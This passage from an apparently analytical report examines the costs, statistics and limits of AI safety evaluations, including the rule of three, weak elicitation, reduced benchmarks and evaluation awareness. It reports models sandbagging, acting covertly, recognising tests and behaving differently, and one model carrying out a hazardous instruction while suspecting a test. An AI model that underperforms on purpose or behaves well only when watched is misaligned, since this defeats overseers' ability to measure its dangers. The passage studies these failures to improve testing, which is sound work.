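- Other work stopped. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused some training for several weeks, and that OpenAI paused some for two.

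Anthropic gives no total for its share, but a separate effort suggests how expensive it can be to strengthen defences across a company. From early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, with most teams finishing by early summer. If each engineer spent 500 hours on this, at the $119 an hour that TasteVal's experts earned, their time would cost about $9 million. This sum isn't part of the incidents' cost, because Anthropic decided to move the engineers before it knew of the incidents.

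Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks are solvable and monitor the model throughout. These precautions add to the cost of every cyber evaluation, but they can still save money. If a test has a 2% chance of an accident that would cost $50 million, the expected cost of an accident is $1 million, about 280 times the $3,550 of compute for AISI's hacking suite. Spending $200,000 on precautions that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce that expected cost by $750,000.

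An analyst should subtract the expected cost of accidents from the value of a test, but shouldn't count every later expense as a cost of the test. Better isolation also protects training and internal use, and a model that behaves recklessly in a test might otherwise have done so later with a customer. The accidents also produced information. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was, and it has since added tests aimed at the behaviour. Learning this from a harmless test would have been much cheaper.

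### Private and social value

How much less a test is worth to the developer than to society depends on the developer's share of the loss. The table shows this for the test in the release example, assuming the developer always bears the full cost of holding a model back.

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Value of the test to the developer | Developer's choice after a flag |
|---|---|---|
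| 100% | $28.75 million | Hold back |
| 50% | $12.75 million | Hold back |
| 25% | $4.75 million | Hold back |
| 10% | Nothing | Release |

A developer that bears a quarter of the loss would refuse to pay $10 million for a test that is worth almost three times as much to society. A developer that bears a tenth would release the model even after a warning, because its expected loss, from a 25% chance of losing $200 million, is slightly less than the cost of holding the model back. Jones points out more generally that AI companies' decisions impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

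Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm, which moves it up the table. But the developer may be unable to pay, even when victims can trace the harm to it. A company with $5 billion in assets can't pay $100 billion in damages, so possible damages above $5 billion don't make it any more careful. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer that would have to pay has its own reason to ask for tests.

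Fines can make up the difference if they are large enough to account for the cases that regulators miss. If the developer bears $500 million of the $2 billion and regulators catch half of all dangerous releases, the fine would have to be $3 billion for the developer to expect to lose the full $2 billion. But a fine can discourage testing if the law treats a company that knew of a danger more harshly than one that never looked. To avoid that, regulators could also penalise companies for failing to test.

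An audit duty requires developers to run the test even when it isn't worth it to them, but it doesn't by itself change what they do after the result. The developer in the bottom row would pay for the audit, receive the warning and still release the model. An audit duty is therefore worth much more if the developer must also publish a bad result or act on it. Publication also brings pressure from outside the courts, such as the questions Anthropic has faced from Congress.

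### Whether huge losses justify any test

A common objection to these calculations is that a large enough loss makes any test look worthwhile. If each death is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all of the about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 million test would then pay for itself by lowering the chance of that outcome by one in 3.4 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, and Righetti warns that it is hard even to distinguish an event expected once in 1,000 years from one expected once in 10,000.

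The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for whether the test result would change the decision to release. As the release example showed, a very large loss can make a test worthless, because even a clean result would not justify release. With a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the test in that example has value only if the chance of disaster is between about one in 1.1 billion and one in 14 million.

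There are also good reasons not to take the $3.4 quadrillion loss at face value. It is about 110 times America's yearly output, and nobody could pay it. People's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk can't be scaled up without limit, because their incomes are finite. Jones accounts for this by weighing spending against lost consumption, and not every risk justifies spending in his model. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, with his other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend would be zero.

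*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies another limit, from computer security research that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on protection, and often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. By this rule, an expected loss of $10 million could justify at most $3.7 million for tests and safeguards together. The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the expected loss.

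Many experts would dispute that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them about 24 kinds of risk. Even assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, they gave each kind at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and dangerous capabilities 12%. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, and they can't simply be added up because the outcomes probably overlap. But if they are even roughly right, the case for testing doesn't depend on one-in-a-billion chances.

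An organisation with a fixed budget can avoid most of this dispute by using cost-effectiveness analysis. Suppose $5 million spent on a new evaluation would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.02 percentage points, while the same money spent on monitoring customers' use of the model would lower it by 0.05. Monitoring is the better choice whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 quadrillion, because both options reduce the chance of the same loss. If the options address different dangers, the organisation can compare the expected number of deaths prevented per million dollars without putting a price on a life. It would need that price, or at least a limit on what it will pay per death prevented, only to decide how large the whole budget should be.

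## How a clean result can mislead

In the release example, the decision-maker knew how accurate the test was. A decision-maker who overestimates a test's sensitivity will trust a clean result too much, and can end up worse off than with no test.

The invented losses are still $2 billion for releasing a dangerous model and $50 million for holding a model back, but the prior probability of danger is now 4% instead of 2%. Releasing the model without a test would cost $80 million on average, so the decision-maker holds it back. Then a test becomes available that the decision-maker believes has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. On those figures, a clean result would cut the chance of danger to 0.9%, low enough to justify release. The average loss with the test would be $20 million ($4 million from holding the model back after a flag and $16 million from missed dangers), which is $30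 million less than the loss from holding back without a test.

But suppose the test's true sensitivity is only 20%, and the decision-maker still releases every model that passes. On average, holding back after a flag costs $2.8 million and missed dangers cost $64 million. The total of $66.8 million is $16.8 million more than holding back without a test would cost. A clean result lowers the chance of danger only from 4% to 3.4%, which is still too high to justify release.

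| True sensitivity | Chance of danger after a clean result | Effect of trusting the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% | Saves $30 million |
| 60% | 1.7% | Saves $14.4 million |
| 40% | 2.6% | Adds $1.2 million |
| 20% | 3.4% | Adds $16.8 million |

When the default is to hold back, the test earns its value by letting safe models out and loses it by letting dangerous ones out:

value = (1 − p) × specificity × H − p × (1 − sensitivity) × (L − H)

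The first term is $45.6 million here, and the second is $78 million times the share of dangers missed. They are equal when sensitivity is about 42%. Below that, the decision-maker would do better to ignore clean results.

Kaur gives a rule that leads to the same limit. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies the odds of danger by no more than 1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds), where the loss ratio is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one needlessly. In this case the loss ratio is 39 and the prior odds are 1 to 24, so the clean result has to multiply the odds by 0.62 or less. The decision-maker believes it multiplies them by 0.21, which would justify release, but it actually multiplies them by 0.84, which does not.

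A poor test does this harm only when people don't know it is poor and a clean result changes their decision. Someone who knew the sensitivity was 20% would hold the model back despite a clean result and lose only the price of the test. At the original prior of 2%, the developer would have released the model without a test, so a clean result changes nothing. The same test is then worth about $5.4 million, because it still catches a few dangerous models.

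A decision-maker who is unsure of the test's sensitivity should use the average. If 80% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 50%, and the test is worth $6.6 million. Learning the true sensitivity before using the test would raise this to $15 million, because the decision-maker could then rely on the test if the figure is 80% and ignore it if the figure is 20%. It is therefore worth paying up to $8.4 million to learn the sensitivity. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the test is run on a model known to have the dangerous ability to measure how often the test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

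### How far past the threshold a model has to be

A test is also more likely to catch an AI model that is far beyond a danger threshold than one that has only just crossed it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this.

They put danger on a single scale, y, and order the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. A function r(y) gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at each level. An AI system automatically fails tests of abilities beyond its own, and success on a test below the threshold doesn't reveal that the system has crossed it. Only the tests between the threshold and the system's true capability can do that. Cut this stretch of the scale into thin slices. The tests in each slice reveal the danger with a probability of r(y) times the width of the slice, and the evaluators miss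 the crossing only if every slice fails to reveal it. Multiplying the chances of failure together gives

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy)

with the integral running from the threshold to the system's true capability. If r is 0.5 everywhere, evaluators catch a system one unit past the threshold 39% of the time and a system two units past it 63% of the time. The break-even sensitivity in the $2 billion case was 42%, so trusting this set of tests would do harm if dangerous systems were typically one unit past the threshold, and good if they were typically two units past.

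In this model, evaluators estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level at which any test succeeds. That estimate is usually too low. With a constant r, the average shortfall soon settles at 1/r, or two units when r is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the delays with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and systems that become one unit more dangerous at each step. With a weaker set of tests, whose detection rate is equivalent to an r of 0.5, evaluators notice the crossing 1.5 steps late on average and have a just under 10% chance of never noticing it. A stronger set with four times the detection rate cuts the average delay to half a step. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody funded harder tests, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 40% with the weaker set. With the stronger set it is still only about 10%, because evaluators will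 probably catch the system between levels 5 and 6, before the rate drops. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time with either set.

Evaluators who spend the whole budget on hard tests have little idea how dangerous systems are as they approach the threshold, and may be unprepared when one crosses it. If evaluators test only near the current estimate, their errors build up over time, and a sudden jump in ability can take them by surprise. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, since evaluators then have to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

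In one simulation, competition between developers causes spending on new tests to start high and then fall quickly. The estimates improve at first, while the early tests still work well. Then systems outgrow the tests, and their estimates' error jumps just after the threshold. A good record at lower levels of danger can therefore encourage trust in the tests just as they stop working.

These results illustrate how testing can fail but don't measure how often it does. Bova and colleagues chose the detection rates for illustration, assumed that tests never raise false alarms, and concluded that r can't yet be estimated from published evaluations. In the formula, every added test also raises the chance of detection, but real tests often share a scaffold or grader, and a flaw in either can affect all of them. If there is a 30% chance of a flaw that hides the ability from every test, the chance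 of detecting the ability can't exceed 70%, however many tests evaluators add.

The single scale is harder to defend. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can have dangerous abilities and still follow its instructions, or the reverse. It adds that the two problems can multiply each other's effects. A system that is moderately skilled at hacking and moderately prone to exceed its authority could then be more dangerous than one that is extreme in only one respect. Bova and colleagues recognise that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, but leave these to future work.

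Real models' abilities don't fit on a single scale. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial control systems, the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking the control systems themselves. Evaluators using a single scale would count that failure as evidence that the model posed little danger. They could use a separate scale for each ability, but they would then need enough tests on every scale and some tests that combine abilities.

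### What zero failures prove

Many safety claims rest on a simpler result, in which evaluators try something many times and nothing bad happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

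Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and calls it very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming that keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

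The best-known application is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A company's driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

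The test takes the fewest miles if the cars have no fatal crashes. If they have them at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone and that some uncertainty will remain whatever they do.

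AI evaluations can run many trials in parallel, so the main obstacle is usually money. The table combines Kaur's trial counts with costs from earlier examples: $1.84 for an average run on the agent leaderboard, $10 for one of AISI's hacking exercises, and $120 for a full-length attempt at The Last Ones.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials without a failure | At $1.84 a trial | At $10 a trial | At $120 a trial |
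|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 | $30,000 | $360,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $55,000 | $300,000 | $3.6 million |

Having an expert spend five minutes grading each of 29,956 answers at $119 an hour would add nearly $300,000. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same bound by more than half, to about 47,000.

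Even the strictest bound in the table may not be strict enough. If a model receives 1,000 malicious requests a day, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one success every ten days. That might be acceptable for a mildly harmful answer, but not for a working plan to cause an epidemic.

The largest of the eight widely used question sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. If a model responded harmfully to 1 in 100 of them, a clean result would be nearly impossible. At 1 in 1,000 it would happen 12% of the time, and at 1 in 10,000, 81% of the time. Kaur assumed these rates because few measurements exist, and the sets don't all measure harmful responses. But the calculation holds for any test of that size, so a clean result provides very little evidence about a rare danger.

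Adding up several upper bounds can overstate the total risk. Suppose evaluators look for ten kinds of failure in 300 trials each and find none. Together, the 3,000 trials put an upper bound of about 1% on the sum of the ten rates. Each rate on its own also has an upper bound of 1%, and adding those bounds gives 10%, but the sum could be that high only if every rate were at its limit and all ten tests came out clean by luck. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how combining the bounds compounds their pessimism. In a decision calculation, an analyst should therefore use a best estimate of each rate and keep the upper bounds for checking how wrong that estimate could be.

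### When the trials are not independent

All these figures assume that each trial is a fresh chance for the failure to appear. Test writers often produce many versions of the same question, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Evaluators would then need about 102,000 trials instead of 29,956 to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, at a cost of about $1 million at $10 each. Kaur notes that the correction is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

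Repeated answers to one question raise the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, a 2023 model, for which Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. That is 1,640 answers but only 328 independent prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer it judged harmful, but not how many answers were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per answer.

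Expert red-teaming is a more extreme case, because someone who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has completed only one trial in Kaur's terms. Another independent trial requires a fresh start, ideally by a different person. Thirty separate week-long campaigns would cost about $143,000 in expert time and, if none succeeded, would support an upper bound of roughly 10% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Because this bound covers a skilled person's full week of attempts, it may be more relevant than a much lower bound per prompt.

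Independent trials can still mislead if they differ from real use. Kaur compared two sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the attack prompts might still resemble real attacks. This is hard to check because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

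### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can miss an ability if they don't give the model what it needs to demonstrate it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model that leaves out its prompts, tools and scaffold is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites Apollo Research's finding that models that fail without tools often succeed with them.

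The clearest measurements are of token budgets. AISI also found that one recent model, given a small budget, could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 20 times that budget, it could handle tasks that take a person about 4 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that fixed budgets can understate newer models' abilities by a growing margin, so a test may become less sensitive from one generation to the next even if evaluators change nothing.

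MIRI finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. Evaluators who reach that point can be fairly confident that more tokens alone wouldn't change the result. But the best models AISI tested were still improving on its simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens, so evaluators haven't always reached that point.

The format of a test can hide abilities too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how question format and scaffolds affect measured safety. It predicts, based on its results on less sensitive subjects, that multiple-choice questions will misrepresent what models know about weapons and hacking. This prediction has not been tested directly, and the paper calls doing so the most urgent next step.

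Weak elicitation is especially misleading when evaluators are looking for bad behaviour, because an incapable agent also does nothing wrong. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studies agents that operate phones. An agent may leave a risky action undone because it declined to act, or because it misread the screen and couldn't find the button. If evaluators count both as safe, they give credit to an agent that may become dangerous as soon as its developer improves its screen reading.

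### Untested routes to harm

A test can work perfectly on the dangers it covers and still miss most dangerous models. Its overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivity to each route to harm, weighted by how likely each route is, and its sensitivity to untested routes is zero. If a test catches 80% of the dangers on the routes it covers, then in the $2 billion case it would have to cover at least 52% of the risk for a clean result to justify release. Evaluators usually don't know how much of the risk their tests cover, because they can't list the routes that nobody has thought of.

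*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, in which Google DeepMind claimed that its model couldn't carry out harmful schemes because it lacked situational awareness and stealth. The outside reviewers wrote three counter-cases challenging claims that DeepMind's argument depends on. In one, they argued that the tests of situational awareness covered too little, that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that DeepMind hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. They also argued that behavioural tests alone can't provide the assurance needed for a high-stakes release, because a model's behaviour on particular tasks doesn't establish what it is unable to do.

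That last objection comes from industries such as aviation, where engineers can inspect how a system works. It may set a standard that no current AI model can meet. The other objections are easier to act on because DeepMind could add different kinds of tests.

A clean result can also mislead because the model may be changed after the test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research suggesting that safety training often suppresses dangerous outputs without removing the underlying abilities, and that a little further training can cheaply restore them. A clean result for the finished model is then weak evidence of what someone with a copy could do with it. This matters less for a model that only its developer can modify, unless someone steals it.

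### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) stresses that the term describes how a model's outputs respond to signs of a test, and that such responses are not evidence of consciousness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. It asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the evaluation as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

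The measurement is itself sensitive to elicitation, because a question that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Scores also depended on which model had produced the records of real use, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in one experiment. The study tested only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

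Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The model may have suspected a test in more of them, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influences its behaviour. The same paper describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

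Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that give advice about physical tasks or control a simulated robot. Among episodes with hazardous tasks and visible reasoning, models mentioned that they might be in a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of those with continuous robot control. Most of the episodes with such remarks came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For that model, 24% of the episodes with these remarks were unsafe, compared with 39% of the rest. In another episode, the model reasoned that it was probably being tested and that refusing might be the right response, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

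The gap between 24% and 39% doesn't prove that recognition made the model safer, since the most obvious tests may also have had the clearest hazards. Even if recognition caused the whole gap, it would barely change the measured rate of unsafe behaviour if it were rare. If the model recognised a fifth of the tests, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 24%, and a developer with a limit of 30% would wrongly clear the model.

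Direct interventions give better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less responsive to signs of a test, and the models' behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. A third study made similar changes to several freely available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

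Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. A model may do something harmful because its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and so raise a false alarm. The paper on sycophancy suggests that some apparent scheming is a response to what researchers seem to expect, though it doesn't rule out the usual explanation. Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming every model is worse than it looks.

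When a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, running more trials may not help. If the model adopts one policy for everything that looks like a test, 30,000 clean trials reveal little beyond that policy. A positive control can also mislead, because the reference model may perform at its full ability while the model under test doesn't.

### Does testing breed complacency?

Some critics conclude that evaluations do more harm than good. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can be used to justify deployment while missing the failures that matter most. For example, a low rate of harmful answers to single questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations, when using tools or against determined attackers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* also warns of "a false sense of security". Bova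 and colleagues describe a scenario in which people who see little evidence of danger cut spending on tests and encourage faster progress.

The usual reply is that an evaluation still gives a lower bound on capability. If the test is valid and the graders are right, a model that completes a harmful task is capable of it. Later failures don't change that, and without the test nobody might have known. Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A model with a 1% rate of harmful responses would produce a clean result on 520 questions only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

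The reply is correct but answers only part of the objection. A lower bound can justify more caution but not less, because the true capability may be anywhere above it. In the $2 billion case with a 4% prior, the developer was already holding the model back, so a test that could only justify more caution would have no value for the release decision. The test's value and its harm both come entirely from the developer trusting a clean result.

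Complacency can do harm even when the developer would have released the model anyway. If the prior is again 2%, and monitoring customers' use of the model costs $5 million and prevents half of any harm, a developer without a test would release the model with monitoring, at an average cost of $25 million. If the developer believes a test has 80% sensitivity, monitoring no longer seems worth its cost after a clean result, so the developer drops it. If the test's true sensitivity is 20%, the average cost rises to about $34.7 million. The test does harm only because it leads the developer to drop monitoring. If the developer had kept monitoring after a clean result, the average cost would have been about $23.4 million.

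There is little direct evidence that clean results change what developers do. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, thinks AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety, but this is one informed person's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* offers indirect support, since the companies that added protections in 2025 did so because their tests couldn't rule out serious misuse. With a clean result, some of them would presumably have released their models without those protections.

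Clean results can also reduce later testing by design. Under the British institute's pilot scheme, a worrying result in a light test triggers a more intensive one, so a clean result can end the inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers choose assessment methods based partly on the abilities they expect a model to have. Both practices are reasonable ways to save money, but a mistake in a cheap test can prevent the more sensitive tests that would have corrected it from being run.

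None of this shows how much people overtrust a clean result. Nobody seems to have compared similar release decisions made with and without one. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same description of a model, add a clean test result for one group, and ask both for the probability that the model is dangerous. They could then compare the difference between the groups' answers with the difference Bayes' rule implies for a test of that sensitivity. An hour of expert time from each of 100 participants, at $119 an hour, would cost about $12,000.

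## Getting more evidence from the same budget

Evaluators can often make a result more reliable without spending more. One way is to choose carefully between running new tasks and repeating old ones.

### More tasks or more repeats

A score is uncertain partly because the evaluators could have picked other tasks, and partly because the model might do better or worse on the same tasks another time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of a score on N tasks, each run R times, as

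variance = (σ² + w/R) ÷ N

Here σ² is the between-task variance, which measures how much the model's chance of success, p, differs from task to task. The within-task variance, w, is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. Repeating tasks reduces only the effect of w, while adding new ones reduces the effect of both variances.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving half of the tasks and a 10% chance of solving the others. Then σ² is 0.16 and w is 0.09. With a budget of 500 runs, the options include:

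| Design | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run each | 2.2 percentage points |
| 250 tasks, two runs each | 2.9 percentage points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 4.2 percentage points |

One run per task is best if new tasks are free, but someone has to write them. If a task costs T to write and a run costs r, the best number of runs per task is

√(wT ÷ (σ²r))

In TasteVal, a task would cost $3,570 to write at the experts' rate, and an attempt by the best model cost $282. With the variances above, the best number of runs per task is 2.7, or about three in practice. If 20 models share the tasks, writing costs only about $180 per task for each model, and a single run is best again. A suite for many models should therefore have more tasks and fewer repeats than a suite for one model. When three runs are best, running each task once would increase the standard error by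 only about 7% on the same budget.

Repeating tasks can't remove the variance between them. Zhou and colleagues measured this limit by running 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%, because models typically got the same result on all five runs of a problem, which left little variation to average out.

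This was a single benchmark, with the models set to answer fairly predictably, and other tests are noisier. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that run-to-run noise accounted for about 54% of the variation in agents' scores on a set of scientific tasks, and the agents' configuration accounted for the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate both variances before committing the rest of the budget.

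The formula assumes that the tasks represent a wider class of dangers. If evaluators care about only one attack, the variance between tasks is irrelevant, and repeating that attack is the only way to measure the model's success rate more precisely.

Evaluators can also repeat some tasks more than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a design that runs every task a few times, then gives most of the remaining runs to the tasks whose outcomes vary most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses disagreements between runs to narrow its confidence intervals. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 answers per model configuration, its intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, which would need about twice as many answers to match them.

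Some evaluations would gain more from extra scaffolds or a wider range of benchmarks than from extra tasks or repeats. On the agent benchmarks that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because evaluators had tried only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This helps with a general ranking, but an evaluator who needs to measure hacking ability can't replace hacking tasks with customer service tasks.

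When evaluators compare two models, they can gain precision for free by giving both the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

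### Choosing fewer tasks

Evaluators can also save money by leaving out tasks whose results they could have predicted. Most methods for finding such tasks draw on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

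The procedure has four steps:

1. Evaluators collect task-by-task results from models that have already taken the whole test.
2. They fit the formula to these results to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination.
3. They choose a small set of tasks. One approach groups tasks that models tend to pass or fail together and keeps one from each group, called an anchor item, with a weight that reflects the size of the group.
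4. They run a new model on the chosen tasks, estimate its ability and predict its score on the rest.

Adaptive selection chooses tasks one at a time instead of using a fixed set. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the task that would reveal most about it. For tasks with equal discrimination, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. A task with a 50% chance of being solved therefore provides about five times as much information as one with a 5% chance.

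In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues reported that they could cut the compute for a large collection of language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models. In 2024, *tinyBenchmarks* used 100 questions from an exam-style test of about 14,000 to estimate models' scores on the full test.

The savings on agent tasks are much smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which would make the tests about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if cost is proportional to the number of tasks. The agents' rankings stayed close to the originals, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94 (1 means an identical order). On the six benchmarks with cost data, the typical saving was $447 per agent.

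The savings are smaller partly because agent benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, so there is less repetition to remove. Scaffolds also change which tasks are hard for an agent. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must take the full test before the reduced one becomes reliable, and about fifteen before it is stable, so an evaluator who expects to test only ten agents has little to gain.

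When there are too few earlier results to draw on, a sophisticated method of choosing tasks can do worse than a simple one. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared ways to choose 32 tasks from a test of computer use, with results from only eight earlier agents. A method based on item response theory misjudged the full score by 8.1 percentage points on average, compared with 5.1 for a random choice balanced by difficulty.

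In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that estimates from item response theory depend heavily on which models and benchmarks went into them. The estimates may therefore not carry over to a new generation of models. They instead have a language model rate what each task demands on 18 fixed scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A model's ability on each scale then doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

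The share of tasks needed varies by benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see when a partial test would have picked the same winner between two agents as the full test. The study required low error rates, proportional coverage of every group of tasks and a verdict in at least three-quarters of comparisons. One benchmark met these conditions with 15% of its tasks and another with 25%, but a third needed 90% and a fourth did not meet them even with 95%.

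### Why smaller tests miss rare dangers

A reduced test can rank models almost perfectly and still be a bad safety test. Ndzomga's filter improves rankings mainly by dropping the hardest tasks, since a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. But a dangerous ability is likely to appear first on those tasks. If a new model is the first that can complete a full network attack, the filter would already have removed that task. Even on an unfiltered 100-task suite, the success might raise the model's score by one percentage point and leave its rank unchanged. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

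Random selection is safer but can still miss a danger. If only two tasks out of 100 would reveal the danger and evaluators keep 40 at random, there is a 36% chance that they drop both. Huang's coverage rule guards against losing a whole group of tasks, but evaluators could still drop the one task in a group that would reveal the danger.

Repeating some tasks more than others has a similar weakness. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of runs on a task, four pilot runs will miss it 92% of the time. Evaluators following a simple version of the two-stage design would then treat the task as settled and use the remaining runs on other tasks. They can avoid this by reserving some repeats for every task where a failure would be serious, whatever the pilot results.

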